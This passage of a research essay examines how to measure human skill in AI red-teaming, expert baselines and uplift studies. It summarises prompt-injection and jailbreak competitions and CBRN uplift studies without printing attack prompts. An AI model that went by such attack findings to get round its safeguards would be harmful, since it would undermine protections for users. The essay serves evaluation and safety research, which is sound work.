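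The researchers couldn't find out what the effective workers had in common. Most of the 115 people who answered a question about education had a college degree, but the data were anonymous, so their answers couldn't be matched to individual results. The researchers also didn't know what subjects the workers were experts in.

A contest in September 2025 came closer to an ordinary test, because every player faced the same 11 tasks, each with a definite solution. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed the logs in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one task. Of those, 98% solved the easiest task, 34% solved the hardest, and 72 players solved all 11.

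The 98% is partly a product of the definition, because only people who solved at least one task were counted. The other 287 registrants solved none, and many may never have tried. The test was also too easy to rank the strongest players. The median player solved ten tasks, and 72 players got full marks, so their scores would not show even large differences in skill among them.

Bozdemir and colleagues also divide the players into two "experience tiers" by the number of tasks they solved. The upper tier is the 124 players who solved ten or more, and the lower tier is everyone else. In the upper tier, 73 players solved the hardest task, compared with one in the lower tier. Some of that gap arises because the hardest task itself counts towards the ten. The logs contain only what players did during the ten days of the contest, so the tiers don't measure prior experience and the results don't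 show how much it matters.

Speed was an equally unreliable measure. The median time from the start of the contest to a player's first solved task was 13.6 hours, and for 68 players it was more than a day. One figure caption describes this as a sign of a divide between experienced practitioners and newcomers. But the median was only about 20 minutes when counted from the moment a player first opened a task, so most of the apparent slowness came from players joining late.

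Red-teamers can differ more in what they find than any of these counts suggest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attempts that had worked in several scenarios. One person made every attempt in the broadest group, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each produced one of the next three groups. Only the fifth group, which covered three scenarios, came from several people.

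The four findings that mattered most widely came from four of 464 participants. Dziemian and colleagues think a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results in general. They are probably right, but their evidence is that contributions were spread unevenly, which can also happen because some people have more free time. The spread reflects both skill and persistence, as the crowd workers' attempts did in 2022. A few of the four may also have been lucky in what they tried first. Their performance in a second competition would help settle this, as it did for forecasters.

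### Experience of being stereotyped as expertise

Some kinds of relevant knowledge don't appear on a CV. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on such universities, and graduates face this prejudice in job interviews and even dating. Kim and colleagues reasoned that the people who face the prejudice know its subtler forms best and would therefore be good at getting a chatbot to produce them.

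Applicants described their own experiences of the stereotype, and the researchers screened out seven people who showed signs of trauma. After a short training session, participants had 45 minutes each and made 82 attempts in total. They judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to call. The success rate was 63%, or 80% if all the ambiguous attempts count as successes, though one participant failed every time.

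Participants said they relied heavily on their own experiences and those of people they knew. One drew on older students' accounts of how hard it was to find work as a private tutor. Several were sure that an outsider couldn't have asked equally good questions. This is believable, but the study can't confirm it, because all 20 participants belonged to the stereotyped group and no graduates of Seoul's universities attempted the same task for comparison.

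Among the 20 participants, those who were more sensitive to bias had more successes, with a correlation of 0.488. With a sample this small, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.77. Because participants judged their own attempts, the correlation could mean that sensitive people are better at provoking prejudiced answers, or just that they are quicker to call an answer prejudiced.

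Recognising a harm and provoking it are separate skills, and the case that lived experience helps is stronger for recognising harm. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This research at least compares the two groups, but it doesn't show whose judgement was better. A project could ask people with lived experience to judge the harms others find, and test separately whether they are also unusually good at finding them.

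The work was harder on these participants than it would have been on outsiders. Their distress rose sharply during the session, their regard for their own group fell, and five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Organisers who choose people for their painful experiences should have good reason to think those experiences help them do the work.

### Why a success rate is a poor measure of skill

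The simplest score for a red-teamer is successes divided by attempts, but it depends on what counts as an attempt. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants could try something, look at the result and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of submissions. Someone who submits only when sure of success will score very well on the second measure and perhaps only average on the first.

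The difficulty of the target affects the success rate even more. In the same competition, the average success rate was 0.5% against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5% against the least resistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A participant who succeeded in 1% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 would have done twice as well as average, while one who succeeded in 6% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done worse than average, despite a success rate six times as high.

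Forecasting tournaments account for differences in difficulty by comparing people who answered the same question. Red-team organisers could do the same, but they would need to match people by task as well as by model, because some tasks are much harder than others. In Anthropic's exercise, only four reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions, at the half-detail standard, compared with more than 30 on the easiest.

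Successes against hard targets are also more informative than successes against easy ones, though a simple tally counts them equally. Dziemian and colleagues took a sample of successful attempts and tried them on other models. Those that had worked on the most resistant model worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on the most resistant one.

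When successes are rare, a short record depends heavily on luck. At a success rate of 3.2%, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 20% chance of finding nothing. Someone with twice that success rate still has a 4% chance. In practice, attempts aren't independent because people learn from one to the next, but an afternoon without a success is still weak evidence that a person lacks skill. Successes also involve some luck, because language models vary in their answers, and many successful attempts failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

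Instructions can raise or lower an attacker's success even when the attacker's ability stays the same. Feffer and colleagues showed this by using a language model as the attacker and varying only its instructions. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises, including those of Ganguli and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, into 45 versions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named the risk very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples of harm also led to more successes, while those that defined harm led to fewer.

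The last two results are less certain, because the five sets of instructions differed in many ways at once, and people may not respond to wording the way a language model does. Still, if two teams work from different briefs, some of the difference in their results may come from how the briefs were written.

Time matters in a similar way. Participants in the Korean study struggled at first and improved quickly once something had worked, and 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes wasn't enough. A session that short partly measures how fast a beginner picks up the task. Active participants in Anthropic's exercise spent about 26 hours each on average, which gives a slow but original person a much better chance. The same people could easily rank differently in the two formats.

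A success rate also counts all findings equally, so ten versions of one mildly offensive answer count for more than one new and dangerous fault. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but not slightly altered copies. The broadest group of findings in their competition had only 63 submissions, less than 1% of all successes, so a count of successes would give little credit to the person who contributed most to what the organisers learned. The 2025 competition with almost 2,000 participants handled this better than most by awarding separate prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to make a model fail. A participant could do well on one of these measures and poorly on the others.

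Prizes influence what people aim for. Anthropic paid once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted model's. Nine reports met that standard on more than six of the ten questions, but none met a stricter standard on more than five. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more if they had had more to gain.

Finally, someone has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 of the crowd workers' attempts on the five-point scale the workers had used to rate their own. Agreement among the four ratings, corrected for chance, was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 with the ratings reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 without the workers' own ratings. With so much disagreement about single attempts, two judges could rank the same red-teamers quite differently.

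The study's conclusions about the chatbots also depended on how the attacks were judged. Larger chatbots were no harder to attack than smaller ones by the workers' own ratings, but by the automated score, chatbots trained on human feedback became clearly harder to attack as they grew. The automated score wasn't independent of red-teamers' judgment, because it came from a model trained on their choices of the more harmful of two answers. In some attempts, workers asked about explosives or drugs, and neither they nor the reviewers necessarily knew enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

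Automated judges are also a problem because people learn to satisfy them. Sharma and colleagues concluded that their red-teamers had mainly exploited the marking scheme. Many high-scoring answers contained the right terms but would have been much less useful to a criminal than their scores suggested. Finding the weak point in a marking scheme takes skill, arguably the very skill a red-teamer needs, but the organisers meant to measure something else. The 2025 competition let participants appeal automated verdicts to human experts. This helps people whose successes the judge missed, but it doesn't correct undeserved successes, because participants don't appeal against those.

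### What one strong member adds to a team

Most red-team exercises are small. Feffer and colleagues list the number of participants for 19 of the exercises carried out by people, and 15 of those had fewer than 100. Adding or removing one person can therefore make a large difference.

A red team doesn't work like Burgman and colleagues' workshops, where it helped to average people's answers. If one member finds a dangerous flaw, the team has found it, however many others missed it. When members work independently and member i has a chance pᵢ of finding the flaw, the team's chance is

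$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

If each of 20 people has a 2% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the team has about a 33% chance of finding it. Replacing one member with someone who has a 20% chance raises the team's chance to about 45%, even though the typical member is no better and the average individual chance has risen by less than one percentage point.

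| Team of 20 | Average member's chance | Team's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 2% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| Nineteen at 2%, one at 20% | 2.9% | 45.5% |
| Everyone at 2.9% | 2.9% | 44.5% |
| Everyone at 4.5% | 4.5% | 60.2% |
| Nineteen at 0%, one at 90% | 4.5% | 90.0% |

The third row is a reason for some caution about this example, because if an organiser knew that the average chance was exactly 2.9%, it would hardly matter whether one member was outstanding or all 20 were slightly better. The average becomes seriously misleading when the differences are larger, as in the last two rows, where teams with the same average find the flaw 60% and 90% of the time. But no organiser knows these chances, so a report can only give an average of something like years of experience, which one exceptional member would hardly change.

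Independence matters at least as much as the size of the differences in skill, because people with the same training tend to try the same things. In the extreme case, 20 people who each have a 2% chance of finding a flaw would all find it or all miss it, so the team's chance would also be 2%. Replacing one of them with an independent person who has a 20% chance would raise the team's chance to nearly 22%. Adding more people like the other 19 would not raise it further.

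A red-teamer's chance of finding a flaw also depends on the kind of flaw. A doctor might have a 20% chance of noticing dangerous medical advice and almost no chance of finding a security hole, while the reverse might be true for a security engineer. A team of 20 security engineers could have a higher average score on a general red-teaming test than a mixed team and still miss the medical problem every time. A team's average skill therefore may not show whether anyone on it can find a particular flaw.

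## How should participants in human baselines and uplift studies be classified?

Labels matter more in human baselines and uplift studies than in red-teaming, where a dangerous flaw is a real finding however the report classifies the person who found it. Readers can learn little from a score of 58% until they know what kind of people got it. Organisers usually sort people into "experts" and "novices" before the test, mostly by degrees, courses and jobs, and some people end up in the wrong group.

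### What a wrong label does to the result

Suppose that real experts score 70% on a test and other people score 30%. If three in ten of an organiser's "experts" are not really experts, the recorded baseline is

$$0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 58\%$$

A model that scores 60% then seems to beat experts, although real experts are ten points ahead of it. If E is the real experts' score, N is other people's score and m is the share of people with the wrong label, the baseline is

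$$B = E - m(E - N)$$

In this example, the baseline falls by four points for every 10% of the group that is mislabelled, and the model outscores it once more than a quarter are mislabelled. The error is largest on tests where experts' and non-experts' scores differ most, which are also the tests where an expert baseline is most important. Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't reduce the error and only makes the organiser more certain of the 58% figure.

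The median is less sensitive than the mean to weak participants. If scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the mixed group's median is about 64%, and the model still scores below it. TasteVal used the best human attempt at each task. A few weak participants can't lower that score, but it rises with the number of people who try.

In an uplift study of novices, the risk is that some participants are unrecognized experts. Suppose novices complete a task 10% of the time without AI and 30% with it, while experts complete it 70% of the time either way.

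| Participants | Without AI | With AI | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All novices | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| One in five is an expert | 22% | 38% | 16 points | 1.7 |

The gain in points falls by only a fifth, but the claim that AI triples people's success no longer holds. A few hidden experts therefore affect ratios much more than they affect gains in points.

Some studies compare novices who have AI with experts who don't. Misclassifying participants in either direction then makes the AI look more helpful, because experts classed as novices raise the novices' score and novices classed as experts lower the baseline. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made this comparison on four biology tests, and the novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three of them. The researchers classed all 57 participants as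 novices based on their self-reported backgrounds.

The novice label was probably right in this case. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy took the multiple-choice tests. With only the internet, they scored 5.1% on a virology test, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 10.4% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. People with much hidden knowledge would have done better. A study can therefore use its control group's scores to check whether its novices really are novices, without running another test.

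The check doesn't always work. On one long task, taken by a different group, participants without AI scored 58%, slightly more than those with it. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given everyone the key research paper, so the high score is weak evidence of what participants already knew. Labels can also go out of date. The ten participants worked on biology questions for two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and may have been less like novices by the end.

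### What reporting standards ask for

*Position* (Wei, Paskov et al., 2025) reviews 115 human baselines against a checklist covering their design, execution and reporting. It concludes that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and models. Claims that a model is "super-human" often rest on such baselines.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. Three of the criteria apply to human baselines.

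| Subject | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or professional experience | How the organisers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable average or other summary | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences between the people's test and the model's |
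| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and problems such as poor motivation |

These are useful requirements, and many of the papers discussed so far would fail them. But a developer could get full credit without testing whether any participant is an expert. McCaslin and colleagues include an invented example of good practice in which 15 experts all hold doctorates and have 4 to 28 years of experience. The example describes them only by biographical markers. This isn't exactly a flaw, because the standard covers the quality of reporting rather than of the study, but a full score isn't evidence that the experts were skilled.

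The 28 criteria don't cover uplift studies, but McCaslin and colleagues offer provisional advice based on interviews with people who had run them. Researchers should state how they defined "novice" and describe participants' age, education and previous experience in the subject. Several interviewees also recommended recording experience with AI and cognitive or behavioural traits, "via tests or questionnaires". Researchers could therefore follow this recommendation using only questionnaires, which are cheaper than tests.

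The interviewees also warned about samples chosen for convenience. A company's employees may be more technically skilled than the people it is worried about, and people with security clearances may know too much about the subject. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most such studies will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI. A participant can therefore be a novice in biology but an expert in using chatbots.

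Developers have sometimes left out the human comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, which came out later. All three included a version of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind omitted the experts' score from its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for six tests, the model scored higher than the experts on three and about the same on the other three.

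That comparison also has a problem, which they acknowledge. On the virology test, the experts had to pick every correct statement from a list, while Gemini only had to choose one correct answer. OpenAI's o3 model, also from 2025, scored 59% in the easier format and 44% in the harder one, on slightly different sets of questions. That 15-point difference is larger than the 12 points lost in the example above, where three in ten experts had the wrong label, so using a different test format can make a baseline misleading even if the experts are perfectly chosen.

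### How one large study chose its non-experts

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* defines non-experts more carefully than most studies do, by setting limits on their knowledge of each field. For chemistry and biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a major or minor in the field or gained equivalent experience through work or a hobby. The radiological part had similar rules and required a course that covered radiation. The nuclear part set no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science.

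The lower limit excludes people who couldn't act on good advice from a model, and the upper limit excludes people who might not need it. Stating both limits is more informative than the word "novice", which could mean someone who has never studied chemistry or someone in the third year of a chemistry degree.

The organisers invited over 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered and filled in a survey about their degree status, their courses and their experience with language models. Staff then vetted every registrant by hand and assigned them to a field. The process yielded 527 usable participants.

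All the facts that decided eligibility were self-reported in the survey. The organisers also used the survey answers on AI experience to balance the groups with and without the model. Manual vetting can catch contradictions and people who say they have a degree, but it can't catch a plausible false answer unless staff have something to check it against. The paper's account of recruitment mentions no transcripts or knowledge tests.

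Self-reported facts deserve more trust than self-ratings, because a question like "Have you finished a chemistry degree?" has a definite answer. The rule about equivalent experience is vaguer, so two hobbyists with the same knowledge could apply it to themselves differently.

A test would help less in choosing novices than in choosing experts. A good test will usually catch people who exaggerate their skill, but those who want to hide it can fail on purpose. Paying participants for correct answers would make this less tempting. Academic transcripts can reveal a degree that someone failed to mention, but they don't show what a person has learned alone.

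The paper's reason for keeping experts out, that their existing ability would inflate the measured effect of the model, is only partly convincing. Experts do well with or without help, so if they are spread evenly across the groups, they would usually shrink the effect, as in the table above. They would inflate it if more of them were in the group with the model, or if the model helped them more than it helped beginners.

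An uneven split of hidden experts between the groups probably couldn't have decided the result alone. Most groups had about 45 people. If the group with the model had four more hidden experts than the group without it, and each scored 40 points higher than the other participants on a 100-point scale, those four would raise the group's average by about 3.6 points. A difference counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale.

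However, one of the study's secondary measures has no control group. It compares the estimated success of model-assisted plans with a fixed threshold based on past cases, and hidden experts would inflate that measure.

The study found material uplift only in the radiological part, and the developer reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after changes to its training and safeguards. The paper attributes the differences between fields to the model, but part of the difference might come from the entry requirements. Participants in the radiological part had to have taken a fairly specialised course, while those in the nuclear part needed no background, and people who know the basics may get more out of a model's help.

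### Screening by claims and by tests

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes an experiment on how AI affects professionals' productivity that combined self-report with testing. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part. To qualify, they had to report a salary above $40,000 and at least a year of experience, rate themselves highly on key professional skills, and pass a screening survey with attention and competence checks. About 90% of applicants didn't get through.

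The screening may have been demanding, but that figure combines everyone who failed for any reason, so it doesn't show how many applicants were incompetent and how many were careless. It does show that the participants weren't typical of the applicants, so the results may not hold for the other nine tenths.

The participants rated their overall professional ability at 4.13 out of 5 on average. Experienced peers gave those who worked without AI an average grade of 3.3 out of 7, while a bonus required at least 5. A reader who saw only the self-ratings would probably have expected better work, but the two scales measure different things, so the grades don't prove that participants overrated themselves.

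Some studies classify participants as experts based on self-ratings alone. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which examines how people respond to financial advice from AI, defines "experts" as the 30% of participants with the highest perceived expertise. These 115 people each had an average self-rating of at least 3.667 on a scale from 1 to 5.

If self-ratings in that group correlated with skill at 0.29, the average in Zell and Krizan's review, only about 42% of these "experts" would be in the top 30% for financial skill. The true share may be higher, because the researchers recruited extra people at both extremes, and a wider range strengthens correlations. Perceived expertise may be the right thing to measure here, since people who think they know finance may resist advice whether or not they do. In that case, "self-described experts" would be a better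 name for the group.

### When experts score low in their own field

Experts score so low on some AI tests that readers may doubt they were experts. On the virology test, for example, experts scored 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues report that in the original 2025 study of that test, the best model of the time outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even within their own specialisms.

Much of the explanation is the scoring. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a participant gets credit only for marking all of them correctly. Suppose there are seven statements and an expert has an 80% chance of being right about each one, independently of the others. The chance of getting full credit is

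$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21$$

An expert who is right 80% of the time therefore scores about 21%. On the same assumptions, the novices' score of 5.1% without AI corresponds to being right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the experts may know a lot despite their low score, and the gap between them and the novices suggests that their credentials reflected some relevant knowledge.

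Models have since scored well above these baselines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, covers a related molecular biology test with the same strict scoring. A score of 33% is enough to beat the median expert, although each expert answered only questions matched to their expertise. Two Chinese models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, scored about 59%. Misclassifying a few experts matters less when the gap is this wide. If the misclassified experts averaged 10% and the whole panel averaged 33%, more than half the panel would have to be misclassified for the real experts to average 59%.

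In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) carefully matched experts to questions in 33 narrow subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The experts predicted the results of recent experiments from descriptions of how each was set up. Three quarters of them held doctorates, but the experts as a group were right only about 20% of the time, within the models' range of 14% to 26%.

That score isn't far above chance. About 40% of the tasks were multiple-choice with three or four options, so someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong could score 10% to 13% overall. But the low score reflects the difficulty of the task more than the specialists' ability, since researchers run experiments partly because even specialists can't reliably predict the results.

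The experts were good at recognising which results they could predict. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. However, rating a question is a different judgement from rating one's own expertise, and the models also did better on the questions the experts considered more feasible. A person could be very good at separating easy questions from hard ones without knowing how their skill compares with that of other chemists.

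Even people's confidence in specific answers isn't always accurate. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts' confidence in their ratings correlated at only 0.056 with whether the ratings were correct, and their familiarity with the subject correlated at 0.013. Zhang and colleagues found that participants scored about 45% with AI and 35% without it on answers they were completely certain of. Stated confidence may help organisers decide which answers to trust in some tasks, but they need to check this for each task first.

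Experts sometimes score low because the field on their CV is broader than their specialism. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemistry experts answered 600 questions and averaged 73.3%, but one of them reached 94.1% on questions within his own specialism. On 94% of the questions, at least five of the eight chose the answer marked as correct, so a majority vote would have scored far higher than the typical expert. A model that scored 80% would beat the average expert but fall short of both the majority vote and the specialist's score in his own area. A report could describe any of these three human scores as "expert performance".

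### When credentials are the right way to choose people

Many of these concerns carry less weight when the goal is to measure how people with virology doctorates perform, because the right sample then includes the weak ones. A laboratory deciding whether to consult a model or a colleague needs to know how good its colleagues are, including the bottom third. In the example at the start, 58% would be the correct average for people with the credential, and a model at 60% really would beat it.

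The reply works only if the credentials are genuine and the participants resemble other people who hold them. Virologists who answer a recruitment email may be more or less skilled than virologists in general. The conclusion also has to be limited to the question studied. A model that beats the average of 20 people with doctorates hasn't necessarily reached the level of a highly skilled virologist, which is what many readers will understand by "expert-level".

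A higher expert baseline can make safety decisions less cautious. Developers may treat a score below the baseline as a reason to think a model isn't dangerous. A model that scores 60% would pass this check if the baseline were 70%, but not if it were 58%. If typical credential holders know enough to cause serious harm, the lower baseline is the relevant one, and a baseline set by outstanding specialists would give false reassurance. McCaslin and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that too low a baseline makes a model seem more dangerous than it is.

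The same reasoning applies to novices. If a safety policy is about people without a science degree, studies should classify participants by degree status, and the novice sample should include a few people who have taught themselves a lot. Removing them would make the group more uniform but less like the population the policy covers.

Choosing experts by their test scores can also introduce a bias. If an organiser keeps the best ten of 20 virologists and reports their average on the test that selected them, luck will inflate it, just as reusing the seed questions inflated the measured performance of Cooke's weighted panels. Using separate questions to choose people and to measure them avoids this bias, and the organiser doesn't have to decide in advance which group is the right one. Everyone with the credential can take both tests, and the report can give the average on the second test for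 the whole group and for those who passed the first. If the first test separated people perfectly, the two averages in the example would be 58% and 70%, and readers could see that a model at 60% falls between them.

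## How can skill be judged when experts disagree about the right answer?

A test of skill needs reference answers, but many judgements about AI safety have none that all qualified people accept. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that life feels pointless, and it replies warmly and suggests seeing a doctor but doesn't mention a crisis line. One psychiatrist might call the reply safe and another negligent. Researchers can't count either psychiatrist's mistakes unless someone can show which of them is right, so they usually measure how closely the experts agree. A few methods are meant to estimate each person's skill without an answer key.

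### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same rating, but it ignores agreement by chance and near misses. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) covers AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. In that paper, two clinicians gave the same rating on a six-point scale 48.7% of the time, but were within one point of each other 88.8% of the time. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argues that treating agreement between raters as a single concept is imprecise and possibly misleading.

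Two common statistics are Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation. Alpha compares how much raters disagree about the same item with how much two ratings picked at random from the whole set would differ:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

On a numerical scale, disagreement can be measured as the squared difference between two ratings. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as much as randomly paired ratings would, and negative when they agree less than that.

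The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{items}}}{V_{\text{items}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

V stands for variance. The second term in the denominator comes from some raters being stricter than others, and the third covers everything else, including carelessness. Some versions leave out the second term, so a strict rater and a lenient one can still be counted as agreeing perfectly.

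Suppose two raters score four chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and then score another four that are more alike.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Same rating | Alpha | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied answers | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Similar answers | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 4, 5 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.00 |

With the varied answers, the raters' scores never match, but both statistics are fairly high because the raters put the answers in the same order. With the similar answers, their scores match half the time and are never more than a point apart, but both statistics are close to zero because the answers hardly differ. A low figure can therefore mean either that the raters disagree or that the answers are very similar.

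### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists first trained together for 90 minutes, with practice ratings and discussion. Each then worked alone, rating answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities without knowing which of four models had written them. Afterwards the researchers interviewed all three.

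The intraclass correlations for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings cancels out some of the noise, but the correlations for the averages were still only 0.22 to 0.56. The table shows these figures and each psychiatrist's average rating for six of the eight qualities.

| Quality | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | A | B | C |
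|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | -0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | -0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | -0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | -0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explains its limits and when to get professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4. A and C had the largest overall gap of any pair, although both specialise in child and adolescent psychiatry, so readers could not have inferred the gap from their specialisms alone.

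Jafari and colleagues stress the disagreement over suicide and self-harm, where ratings differed by an average of 0.598 and 0.566 points, respectively. Ratings differed slightly more for answers about hallucinations (0.602) and least for answers about ADHD (0.461). The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. It was statistically significant, but the comparison is between one of the highest of ten categories and the lowest, so chance may explain more of the gap than the test suggests.

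Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but different ideas of good care, rather than making mistakes. In the interviews, A said the first question was always whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help. C emphasised culture and context. C gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. If both views are reasonable, averaging a 4 from one psychiatrist and a 2 from the other produces a 3 that neither psychiatrist thinks is right.

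For the same reason, Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would help. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and longer discussion might only teach them to conform. Relying on discussion also means assuming that there is a correct answer to find, and B said that nothing like a blood test exists to confirm that a response is good.

The interviews support this account for boundaries, where A and C described different standards and their ratings fit those standards. Other parts of the account are weaker. Jafari and colleagues say C saw the answers as more dangerous than the other psychiatrists did, because C gave the highest ratings for harm, and they take this as a sign of a unified outlook. But their printed rubric gives a 5 to answers with no foreseeable harm, so if the psychiatrists followed it, C saw the answers as safer than the others did.

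They also interpret the negative alpha for boundaries as meaning that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when raters apply different fixed standards. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to -1, though neither would have ranked any answer above another.

### Two cancer experts and a negative correlation

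In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found even lower agreement between experts in a field with more hard data. They asked AI systems to plan a study that would use gene activity to predict which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Some systems could use a package of research guidance and analysis tools. Two experts, who didn't know which systems had the package, rated 21 outputs from 1 to 7.

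For overall quality, the intraclass correlation was -0.15 for a single rating and -0.36 for the average of the two experts' ratings. The correlation estimates a share of variation, which can't be negative, but the estimate falls below zero when ratings of the same output differ more than the outputs seem to differ from each other. Outputs made with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average, while the two experts' ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average. Yao and colleagues work for the company behind the package, but they treat its apparent benefit only as a reason for a larger study.

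The experts disagreed less than the negative figure suggests. Two experts who differ by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale are fairly close. The reported effect size implies that the outputs' average scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points, so the experts had little to distinguish. With 21 outputs, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.3, which was the psychiatrists' best figure. Yao and colleagues list four possible causes of the low agreement: a poor rating scale, too little training, real ambiguity in the task, and outputs that were too alike.

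### Poor rubrics, little training and similar answers

All of those causes except real ambiguity would apply equally to the psychiatrists. A critic could accept every number in Jafari and colleagues' study and still deny that it shows incompatible philosophies.

The rubric for boundaries probably caused the disagreement. It gives a 2 for "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 for a clear statement of the chatbot's role plus a recommendation to see a professional when needed. Many answers could fit neither description. If a chatbot recommends a therapist, doesn't diagnose anything and never mentions that it is an AI, a rater who focuses on the missing disclaimer will choose 2, and one who focuses on the recommendation will choose 4. C and A explained their ratings in nearly these terms. Asking separately whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and whether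 it recommends professional help would probably have produced much higher agreement.

Narrow questions seem to help elsewhere. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) repeated ten medical consultations with a second actor playing the patient. Scores on case-specific items, such as whether the doctor or AI had asked about warning signs, were more consistent between the two actors than several broad ratings, such as how well it had addressed the patient's concerns. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two graders judging the severity of errors in medical notes agreed with a kappa of 0.18 without a rubric, and another pair agreed with a kappa of 0.66 with one. Those graders were AI models, and the two pairs were of different kinds, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

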